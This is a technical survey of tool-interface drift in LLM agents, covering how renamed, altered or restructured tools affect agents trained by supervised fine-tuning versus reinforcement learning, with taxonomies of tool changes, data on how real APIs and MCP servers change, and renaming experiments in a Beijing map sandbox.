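# Tool-interface drift: how LLM agents cope when tools are renamed, altered or restructured

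## How an agent is given its tools and trained to use them

Tool-interface drift is any difference between the tools developers trained an AI agent to use and the tools it encounters in use. An agent consists of a large language model (LLM), which generates text, and software that carries out the operations specified in that text, such as searching a database, making a payment or changing a file. Each available operation is a tool. Tools change when, for example, a company renames a service, retires an old version or adds a required field, and an agent trained before the change has to work with the changed tools.

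Researchers define tool-interface drift differently. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) limits it to changes in a deployed interface that leave the tools' function the same. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose experiments supply much of the controlled evidence, also include tools that keep a familiar name but whose documented behaviour has changed, and tools that have been merged, split or made to depend on one another in a new order. The wider definition is more useful because an agent does not know in advance which kind of change it will face.

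### What the model sees of a tool

A model receives each tool as text. A developer writes a definition with three main parts: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the parameters a call must or may include, with their types. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the service inserts these definitions into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's request. The model can then reply with a call, a short structured text that names one tool and fills in its parameters. Software outside the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either makes another call or gives its final answer.

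A definition and a call might look like this. The tool comes from the environment that Lv and colleagues built; the definition is simplified.

```
Definition:
{"name": "caller_id_lookup",
 "description": "Find which place has this phone number.",
 "parameters": {"tel": "string, required"}}

Call:
{"tool": "caller_id_lookup", "args": {"tel": "00001433"}}
```

The result is another scrap of text, in this case the name of a place.

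Claude receives a tool's schema and the results it returns but never the code that produces them, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. If a programmer changes that code but not the description, the model has no sign of the change until a result looks wrong.

An agent's candidate set is the list of tools it is shown for a task. This list and the definitions in it make up the tool interface, and both can change. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which separate programs (servers) offer tools to a model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list to change over time and recommends that the server notify clients that have requested such notices. It calls for unique names only within one server. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the software that combines them may put a server identifier in front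 of each name, so an agent can see an unfamiliar name even though the tool's owner has changed nothing.

Renaming a tool should be harmless if the model copies the new name from the prompt. Whether it does so depends on the habits it formed in training.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

The raw material of training is the trajectory: the sequence of an agent's tool calls and the results it received, usually with some written reasoning in between. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories, normally ones that reached a correct answer. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, a paper on training agents for tasks of several steps, write the quantity that SFT minimises in the standard way. For one request *x* and one expert trajectory *h\** it is

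L = − Σₙ log π_θ(h\*ₙ | x, h\*₍<ₙ₎)

Here π_θ is the model with its adjustable weights θ, and h\*ₙ is the *n*-th token (a word or fragment of a word) of the trajectory. The sum leaves out tool results, which come from the environment and serve only as context. It covers only the tokens that the expert generated, including tool names, so each time the recorded expert called `caller_id_lookup`, training raised the probability of exactly that string in that situation. SFT gives detailed guidance at every step but, as Du and colleagues note, ties the model to one recorded route when several would have worked. This drawback can outweigh the benefit. In their tests, SFT lowered the average score of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, from 25.9 to 22.7 across three tool-use benchmarks.

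Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same request and a program scores each one. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the model. If two of eight attempts succeed, training reinforces the calls in those two, including any that contributed nothing. If all eight fail with the same score, comparing them yields no training signal, which is one reason RL struggles with long tasks that a model almost never completes. RL shows the model no correct call to copy, and a tool's name matters only to the extent that calls using it lead to reward. In Lv and colleagues' tests, RL left less rigid habits than SFT did, but it still left some.

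### Tools in training and tools in use

Lv and colleagues state the problem formally. A user makes a request *q*. At step *t* the agent takes an action *a_t*, in most cases a tool call, and the environment returns an observation *o_t*, the result. The agent chooses each action by a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the history so far:

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | h_t), where h_t = (q, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

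Training fits θ with one set of tools, A_train. Drift in the tools means that

A_test ≠ A_train

This is a case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it later encounters. A policy fitted to the training data is not guaranteed to behave sensibly on the new data. The history *h_t* does not explicitly include the tool definitions, but in practice they are in the prompt, and Lv and colleagues put them there in both training and testing. The agent in these experiments could therefore always read the names and descriptions of its current tools.

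Even commercial models benefit from familiarity with a particular interface. Anthropic publishes fixed schemas for a handful of common operations, such as running shell commands and editing files, and reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories with those exact signatures. It advises developers to prefer these schemas to custom tools that do the same job, saying that Claude calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better. Anthropic does not say how large the difference is.

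### Why one error leads to another

An agent's errors carry forward, unlike an image classifier's, because the result of each call enters *h_t* and conditions every later decision. If a wrong call returns the wrong place, the agent will look up that place's coordinates and compute a wrong distance from them, even though both later calls are correctly formed.

Researchers in imitation learning, much of which is in robotics, call this general pattern compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation. The learner trains on situations that the expert visited. In use, a small error takes it somewhere the expert seldom went, where it has had little practice and is more likely to err again. Suppose a task has *H* steps, the learner makes its first mistake at any given step with probability of about ε, and it never recovers. A mistake at step *t*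 spoils that step and all that follow, about *H − t* of them, so the expected loss over the whole task is roughly εH²/2. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this squared term to the learner's inability to recover.

One standard remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and trains it again on the answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble comes from task length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, querying an expert gives no advantage over plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) says that methods like DAgger often do better in practice, but that the experiments typically did not isolate the effect of the training loss, and that the gains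 may have causes unrelated to length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that a language model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. It starts from a simple model of a long task: if each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the agent never corrects itself, then all *t* steps succeed with probability *pᵗ*. At 95% per step, a chain of six calls succeeds about 74% of the time. The paper then shows that the independence assumption fails. Models had to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list supplied in the prompt, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the main comparison of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in the earlier conversation, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, and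 more planted errors caused a larger drop. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it, so the finding should not be assumed to hold for every current agent.

Studies of complete agent runs show a similar pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The fault behind the failure entered a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used LLM judges to separate new mistakes from consequences of earlier ones, and found that the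 share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. The mistakes that cluster near the start include assuming that a tool or version is present when it is not.

Neither study altered any tools, so neither shows how much of the damage a changed interface would cause. Measuring that requires an environment in which the experimenter can change one thing and keep everything else the same.

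### The Beijing map sandbox

Lv and colleagues built such a sandbox and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. The sandbox holds public data on places in Beijing, listing each place's name, phone number, coordinates, district and category. To stop the model from answering from memory, they replaced every name with a random string and every phone number with arbitrary digits, and they drew the training and test questions from separate parts of the database.

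The agent has 12 tools. Nine of them start from one of three identifiers:

| Starting from | Next identifier | District | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `search_map_coordinates` (coordinates) | `administrative_division_query` | `fetch_poi_category` |
| Coordinates | `find_contact_at_coords` (phone number) | `reverse_geocoding` | `venue_type_identifier` |
| Phone number | `caller_id_lookup` (name) | `regional_mapping_by_tel` | `service_catalog_search` |

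The other three are `calculate_distance_by_coords`, which takes two sets of coordinates, and `get_adult_cost_by_name` and `get_child_cost_by_name`, which return discounted ticket prices.

The tools convert a name to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number to a name, but not the reverse, so the agent has to plan its calls. To locate the place with phone number 00001433, it can't go straight from the number to coordinates. It has to call `caller_id_lookup`, which returns a name such as "sqtdfxvz", and pass that name to `search_map_coordinates`, which returns 116.445179, 39.953269. Questions in the dataset need between one and six calls; 28.4% need two, and nearly 40% need three or more.

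To generate each question, Lv and colleagues first chose a starting fact and an answer, then worked out the chain of tools connecting them and had an LLM phrase it all as a natural request. This gave 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2024 that is small compared with the strongest systems of late 2026. They trained one copy by SFT for 800 steps and another by RL, using GRPO, for 280 steps. The RL reward was 0.8 times accuracy plus 0.2 times a score for correct format.

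The ratios in the paper's appendix imply that, before any tool changed, accuracy was about 29% for the untrained model, 82% after SFT and 91% after RL. The SFT model had already reached 81% by step 400, so the second half of its training barely improved accuracy on familiar tools.

Lv and colleagues often report retained accuracy, which is a model's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before it. This makes versions with different starting points comparable, but a loss of nine percentage points is nearly a third of the untrained model's score and only a tenth of the RL version's. In many tests, they changed only one tool. The accuracies they report for those tests are multiples of 1/880, which indicates that they scored all 880 questions, including the many that never needed the altered tool. A modest overall drop can therefore hide a severe drop on the questions that needed that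 tool.

To test whether the sandbox's tidy, invented responses caused the failures, Lv and colleagues replaced `calculate_distance_by_coords` with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company. They substituted real responses in the training and test data and retrained both versions of the model. The RL version still kept more of its accuracy than the SFT version when tool names changed, and the SFT version still tended to continue as before when a response redirected it to another tool. The test covered only one of the 12 tools and used the same seven-billion-parameter model, and the researchers still introduced the tool changes themselves. The results make artificial responses an unlikely explanation for the failures, but do not show how a larger model, or one with more varied training, would perform.

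## The kinds of change and how to tell them apart

In a toolset like the Beijing sandbox, an agent's route to an answer depends on the set of functions, the link from names to functions, and the dependency graph. The functions are the operations that turn particular inputs into particular outputs. The link from names to functions determines what runs when the agent writes `caller_id_lookup`. The dependency graph shows which tools need the output of which others. In the sandbox, for example, an arrow runs from `caller_id_lookup` to `search_map_coordinates`, which needs the name that the first tool returns. Lv and colleagues divide changes to tools into surface drift, semantic conflict and structural reconfiguration, which differ in which of these three things they preserve.

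Surface drift changes names or wording but not the functions or the graph. A developer might rename `caller_id_lookup` to `phone_to_place`, or to a random identifier such as `Tool_2A3D`, as Lv and colleagues did in one test. Either way, the tool still turns a phone number into a name, and the agent's next call is the same as before.

In a semantic conflict, a tool keeps its name but does something different, and its description correctly states the new behavior. In Lv and colleagues' example, a tool that used to multiply a value by 0.5 now multiplies it by 0.1. If `get_child_cost_by_name` changed this way, it would still take a name and return a price, and the graph would look the same, but the price would be a fifth of what it was.

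Structural reconfiguration changes the graph. A developer could merge two tools into one that returns coordinates directly from a phone number, or split `calculate_distance_by_coords` into a tool that plans a route and another that measures it. A developer could also reverse the order of two steps, so that an agent that now needs a place's coordinates to find its phone number would instead need the phone number to find the coordinates. The agent may still be able to answer all the same questions, but not with the sequence of calls it learned.

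### A test by translation

We can test which definition applies by taking any call *c* that worked before the change, with result *R(c)*, and asking how to get the same result now. We write *R′* for the results after the change.

- Surface drift: some fixed rule *ρ* for swapping names gives *R′(ρ(c)) = R(c)* for every old call.
- Semantic conflict: the tool still accepts *c* as written, but *R′(c) ≠ R(c)* for at least some calls.
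- Structural reconfiguration: no rule works one call at a time, because the agent needs a different number of calls or has to gather information in a different order.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* uses this kind of translation to score models' calls. After renaming a parameter, the experimenters rewrite the benchmark's correct call in the new schema and compare the model's call with the rewritten one.

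The categories overlap, though, because the graph depends on the functions. An arrow runs from tool *i* to tool *j* when *j* takes as input the type of thing that *i* returns. Reversing the arrow requires changing what at least one of the two tools accepts or returns, which changes that tool's function.

Suppose a developer reverses the sandbox's loop of names, coordinates and phone numbers. The tool that takes a phone number must then return coordinates instead of a name. If the developer keeps calling this tool `caller_id_lookup`, the reversal also creates a semantic conflict, because a familiar name now has a different function. If the developer renames it `coordinates_by_phone`, both the name and the order are unfamiliar to the agent. A drop in accuracy after a reversal may therefore come partly from the changed names or functions. Isolating the effect of order would require a comparison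 where names and functions change to a similar degree but the order stays the same.

The dependence is one-way, because a function can change, as with the new discount, without changing the graph or any input or output type.

### How the agent could find out

Changes also differ in how an agent could know about them. The interface text may reflect the change before the agent acts, a message may reveal it after a call, or there may be no sign. The table combines these three possibilities with the three kinds of change, using invented changes to the sandbox tools as examples.

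| What changes | Visible in the names, descriptions or schemas | Revealed by an error or other returned message | No sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names or wording, not the function | The list shows `phone_to_place` where it used to show `caller_id_lookup` | The list still shows `caller_id_lookup`, but calls to it return a notice to use `phone_to_place` | The server accepts both names, so the agent has nothing to learn |
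| The function behind a familiar name | The description of `get_child_cost_by_name` gives a new discount | `caller_id_lookup` rejects a bare number and asks for an area code | `get_child_cost_by_name` starts returning cents |
| The dependencies between tools | The list gains a tool that goes from phone number to coordinates, accurately described | `search_map_coordinates` rejects names and asks for a phone number | `search_map_coordinates` returns the previous place's location unless another tool has run first |

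Semantic conflict, as defined here, covers only the cell where a tool keeps its familiar name and its description states the new behaviour. The other two cells in that row are undocumented changes. The difference matters when judging an agent, because ignoring a new discount stated in the prompt is an avoidable reading error, while taking cents for dollars when nothing warned of the change is not a reading error at all.

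Tool responses vary in how clearly they reveal a change. Lv and colleagues' tests include explicit instructions ("ID 1024 is deprecated, use ID 2048"), bare error codes, and empty results with no warning. An empty result from a phone number search might mean that the tool has changed, that the service is down, or that no place has that number.

### Hard cases

Suppose the `tel` parameter of `caller_id_lookup` is renamed `phone`. This is surface drift, since replacing the old key with the new one repairs every old call. Software engineers would still class it as a breaking change, because an ordinary program that sends `tel` will fail. Whether a change breaks old programs is therefore a separate question from whether it preserves the tool's function. An LLM agent receives the current schema with each request, so it may cope with a renaming that would stop an ordinary program. But it may also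 make mistakes after changes that wouldn't affect an ordinary program, such as the addition of a tool that resembles an old one.

A change in a price's unit from cents to dollars is harder to classify. It is better to treat it as a change of behaviour, because the old call now returns a number with a different meaning, which the agent will use in sums and later calls. One could argue that only the representation has changed, since 1250 cents and 12.5 dollars are the same amount. The change is a semantic conflict if the description gives the new unit, and an undocumented change if it does not. The schema does not reveal it, because both values have the type "number". If the tool returned "12.50 USD", the result would include the new unit, and the case would be closer to a new output format, such as the switch from structured data to Markdown tables that Lv and colleagues also tested.

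A changed default affects only the calls that omit that parameter. If a search tool's default radius grows from one kilometre to five, for example, calls that don't set a radius return more places. Whether the change affects an agent therefore depends on which calls it has learned to make.

When a tool gains a required field, the kind of change depends on where the field's value comes from. If the value is in the user's request or never varies, such as a `city` field that is always "Beijing", a simple rule can still translate every old call. If only another tool can supply the value, the change is structural because it adds a dependency between the two tools.

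A change in wording alone can lead an agent to call tools in a different order. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how agents cope with altered versions of real Model Context Protocol servers, describes a case involving a train-ticket tool that accepts either the name or the code of a station. An update added optional price filters and a note, in a parameter's description, that another tool could supply the codes. Before the update, the agent asked for all trains between two cities in one call. Afterwards, it looked up station codes first and then searched only one pair of stations, even though the tool still accepted names and the old plan would have worked.

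The next case is a near-synonym with a narrower scope. Suppose a developer replaces `caller_id_lookup` with `business_phone_lookup`, which covers shops and restaurants but not parks. The change looks like a renaming, and treating it as one works until someone asks about a park. It is neither surface drift, because the function is narrower, nor semantic conflict, because the familiar name is gone. The three definitions have no term for a new name combined with a changed function, yet real replacements are probably often of this sort. Liu and colleagues' own rule for replacing a tool requires only that the new one cover the old one's main uses. In experiments on renaming, a researcher who has an LLM invent synonyms needs to check that each has the same scope as the original, or the result will mix the effects of the new name with those of the changed function.

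A stale example in a tool's description doesn't change what the tool does. The schema of `caller_id_lookup` might now require `phone` while a sample call in its description still uses `tel`. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* treats this as a change that preserves meaning, which is right for the tool, but the agent now has an interface that contradicts itself. The left-hand column of the table depends on accurate text, and an agent that follows a stale example will produce an invalid call.

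Finally, a developer may add a tool that overlaps an old one. Every old call still works, so there is no change by the translation test, but the candidate set is different, and this affects the chance of choosing wrongly. If the new tool offers a shortcut, as a merged tool does when the originals stay available, the change is also mildly structural, because the old plan still works but is longer than necessary. If the new tool merely resembles an old one, the change is best described as a change to the candidate set alone. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, added tools caused most of the performance loss in Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model.

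Two tools can share a name, so that the name no longer identifies a single function. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents cope with faults seen in deployed systems, includes five versions of this problem. They differ in whether the wrong tool has a description and whether its parameters are correct. The researchers trace the problem to a reported bug in which OpenAI's software for building agents froze because two servers had registered the same tool name.

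### How published schemes divide the changes

Lv and colleagues' three kinds of tool change are part of a larger scheme that covers four things: the user's queries, the tools, the observations returned to the agent, and the task domain. A change of domain, such as moving an agent from address queries to medical registration, alters the other three together. Only the tools part concerns the interface alone. A vague question, for example, is not tool-interface drift. The observations part includes new output formats, ordinary failures, and notices that a tool is obsolete. An agent can learn about a change to the tools from such a notice, so it helps to distinguish what changed from how the agent finds out.

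*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* is narrower and more formal. It writes an interface as

I = (d, s, C)

where *d* is a tool's description, *s* its argument schema and *C* the candidate set. Drift is then a combination of three operators,

Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d

each of which edits one component and leaves the correct call the same in meaning. In the experiments, δ_d adds stale examples or marketing language, δ_s renames or reorders parameters, and δ_c adds distractor tools. Because the right answer never changes in substance, any loss of accuracy reflects the model's handling of the interface, and the experimenters can switch on one operator at a time. The cost is that the scheme leaves out semantic conflict and structural reconfiguration altogether. The experiments also omit some changes that could fit the formula, including narrower types and replaced lists of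 permitted values.

Zhou and colleagues start from the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard model of someone acting with incomplete information: a hidden state, observations that give partial evidence about it, actions, transitions from one state to the next, and rewards. They sort 22 perturbations by the component that each one disturbs:

- Observation (four types): typing errors, rephrased requests, and reworded tool or parameter descriptions.
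- Action (six): the five same-name impostors and a similar but incorrect tool.
- Reward (six): misleading descriptions or response times, combined with various changes to tool names.
- Transition (six): failures after the agent's first call, such as a timeout, a refused login or a message that a parameter is no longer valid.

This puts ordinary service failures in the same framework as changed tools, and each type is based on a documented software bug or published study. The divisions fit interface drift less well. A reworded description is classed under observation and a misleading one under reward, although both reach the agent as text in the prompt. With a misleading description, the text becomes wrong while the tool stays the same, which is the reverse of an undocumented change. The message about an invalid parameter replaces only the result of the first call, and a retry with the correct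 tool then earns full credit, so the test measures persistence at least as much as adjustment to a new schema.

Liu and colleagues take the software developer's point of view. They derived 11 operations from the histories of real servers, each of which changes a tool, a parameter or a description. Their operation for removing a tool transfers its essential behaviour to another tool, so it is a form of merging.

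| Scheme | Reworded description | Familiar tool with new behaviour | Added similar tool | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Tools | Tools | Tools | Tools |
| *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* | Description | Excluded | Candidate set | Excluded |
| Zhou and colleagues | Observation, or reward if misleading | No type | Action | No type |
| Liu and colleagues | Description level | Tool or parameter level | Tool level | Tool level |

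Overall "robustness to drift" scores from these different schemes are therefore not comparable. A model could score well on reworded descriptions and added tools without ever being tested on a familiar tool that now does something else.

### How real tools change

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* compares its artificial changes with 11 official changelog entries from 2022 to 2026 to check that they resemble real ones. The entries came from Notion, which makes workspace software, and Stripe, a payments company. Six matched the paper's changes to descriptions or parameters. Three resembled its changes to the candidate set, because the company had added or consolidated neighbouring tools. Two were structural changes outside the paper's definition. The cited Stripe entries include a renamed parameter for settlement timing and the replacement of the methods for upcoming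 invoices with a new one for previews. Eleven hand-picked entries can't show how common each kind of change is, and changelogs contain only changes that a company chose to announce.

Studies of web APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another over the internet, are far larger. *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) compared successive specifications of 3,075 APIs and counted 506,273 changes of 195 types. About 30% of the changes would break existing programs and 36% would not. Whether the remaining 34% would depended on how strictly the programs on either side handle unexpected data. The most common change was a new path, roughly equivalent to a new tool, with 37,928 instances. New optional fields in requests outnumbered new required ones by about eight to one. The most common breaking change was a different data type in a response.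 927 of the APIs never made a clearly breaking change.

The sample consists of open-source projects with at least ten recorded revisions, so it leans towards actively maintained APIs. The method also compares only specifications, so it would miss a change from cents to dollars if the specification stayed the same.

In interviews with 17 practitioners for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), 12 gave new functionality as a reason for breaking an interface, nine gave improvements to existing functionality, such as merging similar workflows, and six gave better design. Apart from urgent fixes and migrations, they made breaking changes only every three to six months, to give users of the interface time to prepare. The paper also cites a 2013 finding that more than 80% of changes to web services are refactorings, which are meant to reorganise software without changing what it does.

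Tools built for agents seem to change quickly. Liu and colleagues examined 9,273 versions of 515 Model Context Protocol servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools present at the start and withdrawn another 22.1%. The six most common patterns were:

- a reworded tool description
- a new tool
- a reworded parameter description
- a new optional parameter
- a replaced tool
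- a reworded tool description together with a new optional parameter

Some tools also added required parameters or switched existing ones between optional and required, but these changes were not among the six. Much of the "modified" share may therefore be rewording or additions that leave old calls valid. In a separate weekly test of 1,869 remotely hosted servers over three months, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, so an agent may be more likely to find a server unusable than subtly altered.

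Two studies of the protocol's public registry, a catalogue where developers list their servers, appear to disagree about how fast its entries change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of 21,643 servers in August 2026 and found that 51.1% of those with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or network address. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found that only 11.9% of entries, and 3.3% of descriptions, changed within 30 days. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

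Most of the gap comes from different denominators and periods. Kraishan's figure covers only the 8,900 servers with several versions, over up to eleven months. As a share of all servers in the census, it is about 21%.

Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of servers with several versions made a "silent semantic" change. This category includes any rewritten description, however harmless, and moves to a different network host, which 4.2% of these servers made. The figure is therefore mostly not evidence that tools behave differently under the same name. The registry does not store the definitions of individual tools, and the descriptions that Bharti tracked are summaries of whole servers, limited to 100 characters. Neither study can show how often the text that an agent reads about a particular tool has changed, or how often the tool's behaviour has.

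Finding undocumented changes requires calling the tools. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real servers, then sent the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks with the software versions fixed. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with legitimately updated content, which hardly counts as a change to the tool. Three others worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation, because their software allowed two major versions of a component that checks inputs. The last, which recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, drifted until its responses had no similarity to the originals under the researchers' measure, though its recorded version number stayed the same. On the strictest reading, one of the 59 tools changed the substance of its answers without notice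 in under three months. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, and the researchers sent only requests that read data, so tools that make payments or alter files could behave differently.

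## Renamed tools that behave as before

Renaming is the simplest case of surface drift. Lv and colleagues tested it in the Beijing sandbox by renaming one tool at a time. They compared their SFT and RL versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the released model, which had not been trained in the sandbox ("untrained" below).

The mildest test inserted a word or character into the tool's name, changing `search_map_coordinates` to `search_for_map_coordinates`. The second replaced the name with a synonym, `lookup_location_latlong`. The third replaced it with a random identifier, `Tool_c3d8`, so that only the description and parameters showed what the tool did. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

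| Change | New name | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Insertion | `calculate_the_distance_by_coords` | 28.3 | 81.7 | 91.1 |
| Insertion | `search_for_map_coordinates` | 30.3 | 81.6 | 89.8 |
| Insertion | `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` | 29.2 | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Synonym | `calculate_separation_via_positions` | 27.6 | 81.6 | 91.4 |
| Synonym | `lookup_location_latlong` | 24.1 | 75.5 | 91.7 |
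| Synonym | `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Random identifier | `Tool_a2fb` (distance) | 22.5 | 60.2 | 87.8 |
| Random identifier | `Tool_c3d8` (coordinates) | 23.2 | 68.4 | 91.0 |
| Random identifier | `Tool_r6t7` (adult price) | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

When tools were renamed with synonyms, the RL copy scored 88–92% and the SFT copy scored 75–82%. With random identifiers, the RL copy scored 79–91% and the SFT copy 60–68%. Lv and colleagues attribute the gap to symbolic anchoring, or choosing a tool by its memorised name instead of its current description. Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, because the sampling error on 880 questions is more than one point.

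In one published transcript, the tool was listed as `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the SFT copy called `search_map_coordinates` and got an error that no such tool was registered. It then made up coordinates for the place and passed them to the distance tool. Such failures were rare with this name, which lowered the SFT copy's score by less than one point overall.

### One name can do most of the damage

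Averaged over the three tools, the SFT copy scored 76.7% when a few characters were inserted into the tool's name and 78.5% when the whole name was replaced with a synonym. Nearly all the harm from insertions came from one name, `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, which cut accuracy by 15 points. The other two insertions each cut it by less than one point, so the averages don't show that insertions are generally more harmful than synonyms.

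Questions about ticket prices make up 34.1% of the dataset. If the test set has the same proportion, a 15-point loss over all questions equals about 45% of the price questions, and must equal a larger share of those about adult tickets. The rate of invalid calls also rose about 35-fold, to 17.3%, as expected if the model kept writing the old name.

SFT created this weakness. The untrained model scored 29.2% with the new name and 29.3% with the old one, so the inserted digit did not make the tool harder to understand. Under the new name, the model retained 98% of its accuracy after 200 steps of SFT, 73% after 400 steps and 81% after 800.

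This name may have done more harm than the others partly because it starts like the name it replaced. A model writes a name one token at a time, so where the two names diverge, it may continue with the memorised ending instead of the correct one. After `get_`, the SFT copy had learned to continue with `adult` or `child`, never with `1`. A synonym that starts with `fetch_` avoids this problem, which might explain why it did less harm to the same tool. But the shared opening can be only part of the explanation, because `calculate_the_distance_by_coords` also starts like the name it replaced and did almost no harm.

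The RL copy lost 12 points when the adult-price tool's name was replaced with `Tool_r6t7`, but less than half a point with `Tool_c3d8`. The SFT copy lost the most when the distance tool was given a random identifier. A developer who tests one renamed tool therefore learns little about how the agent will handle another, and an average over several can hide a tool that the agent has almost stopped using correctly.

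### A changed keyword in every call

Lv and colleagues also changed a keyword that occurs in every tool call. The model had learned to put a tool's parameters after `args`, and the new prompt required `arguments` instead. (The paper's main text gives the opposite direction, but the example prompts in its appendix run from `args` to `arguments`.) Accuracy barely changed, going from 82.3% to 81.6% for the SFT copy, from 91.4% to 92.4% for the RL copy and from 29.3% to 31.8% for the untrained model.

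The SFT copy was trained on `args` with every tool, and so saw it more often than any one tool's name. Yet it stopped using `args` without difficulty, provided that the sandbox no longer accepted it. This is surprising if repetition makes habits hard to change.

Two features of the test may have made the switch easy. The prompt includes a template of a correct call, so the model can copy the keyword from it. The same keyword is also right every time, so the model doesn't have to choose one. But to write a tool's name, the model first has to decide which of 12 tools it needs, and a memorised link between a type of question and a name can interfere with that decision.

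### What a random identifier takes away

By the translation test, `Tool_a2fb` is surface drift, but such a change still affects the model. The name `calculate_distance_by_coords` briefly summarizes what the tool does, and replacing it with a random identifier leaves the model with only the description as a cue. The description still contains the information. The entry for `Tool_r6t7`, for example, explains that the tool calculates the discounted price of an adult ticket from a place's name.

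The untrained model serves as a control because it had no chance to memorise the sandbox's names. Random identifiers lowered its score by 6 to 8 points, compared with 14 to 22 for the SFT copy and up to 12 for the RL copy. Judged by points lost, SFT seems to have made the model much more dependent on familiar names.

The results look different when measured by the share of accuracy each model kept: 74–79% for the untrained model, 73–83% for the SFT copy and 87% to nearly 100% for the RL copy. By this measure, the SFT copy depended on meaningful names about as much as the untrained model, and the RL copy depended on them less. Both comparisons are uncertain because the untrained model answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly, probably the easier ones, and these may need the renamed tool more or less often than the rest. Still, it would be wrong to attribute the SFT copy's whole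 loss to memorised names, because the untrained model, which had no names to memorise, also lost about a quarter of its accuracy.

The untrained model also serves as a control for the synonyms. `lookup_location_latlong` lowered the SFT copy's score by about 7 points, but it also lowered the untrained model's from 29.3% to 24.1%, so the name may simply be harder to match to a question about a place's location. With `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, both trained copies lost about 4 points and the untrained model lost none, which suggests that training caused the drop. The clearest evidence of a habit acquired in SFT therefore comes from `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, even though it seems a mild change.

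Replacing tool names with meaningless labels hurts performance more in some tests than in others. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) replaced every tool name with a neutral label such as `function_01` and every parameter name with one such as `arg_01`, but left the descriptions intact. The test used 2,501 single-turn questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool calls. Without further training, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell from 84.2% to 82.0% and Qwen2.5-3B's from 63.7% to 61.5%. For these two small models, good descriptions made up for most of the information lost with the names.

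A neutral label can even do less harm than a synonym. Tajdini and colleagues repeated a test from PIPE, a study of agents trained on recorded trajectories. AgentLM-7B's score on a shopping task fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when `search` and `click` became `find` and `press`, but only to 75.7 with neutral labels.

Research on computer code offers a parallel. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested whether models could still predict what a program does after its variables and functions had lost their meaningful names. Accuracy consistently fell, by amounts that varied with the model and dataset, even though the names don't affect how the program runs. The paper also suggests that familiar names may help a model recall memorised answers. This makes any renaming test on a public benchmark harder to interpret, because a drop in accuracy may mean that the model has lost useful information or that it no longer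 recognises a question it has seen before.

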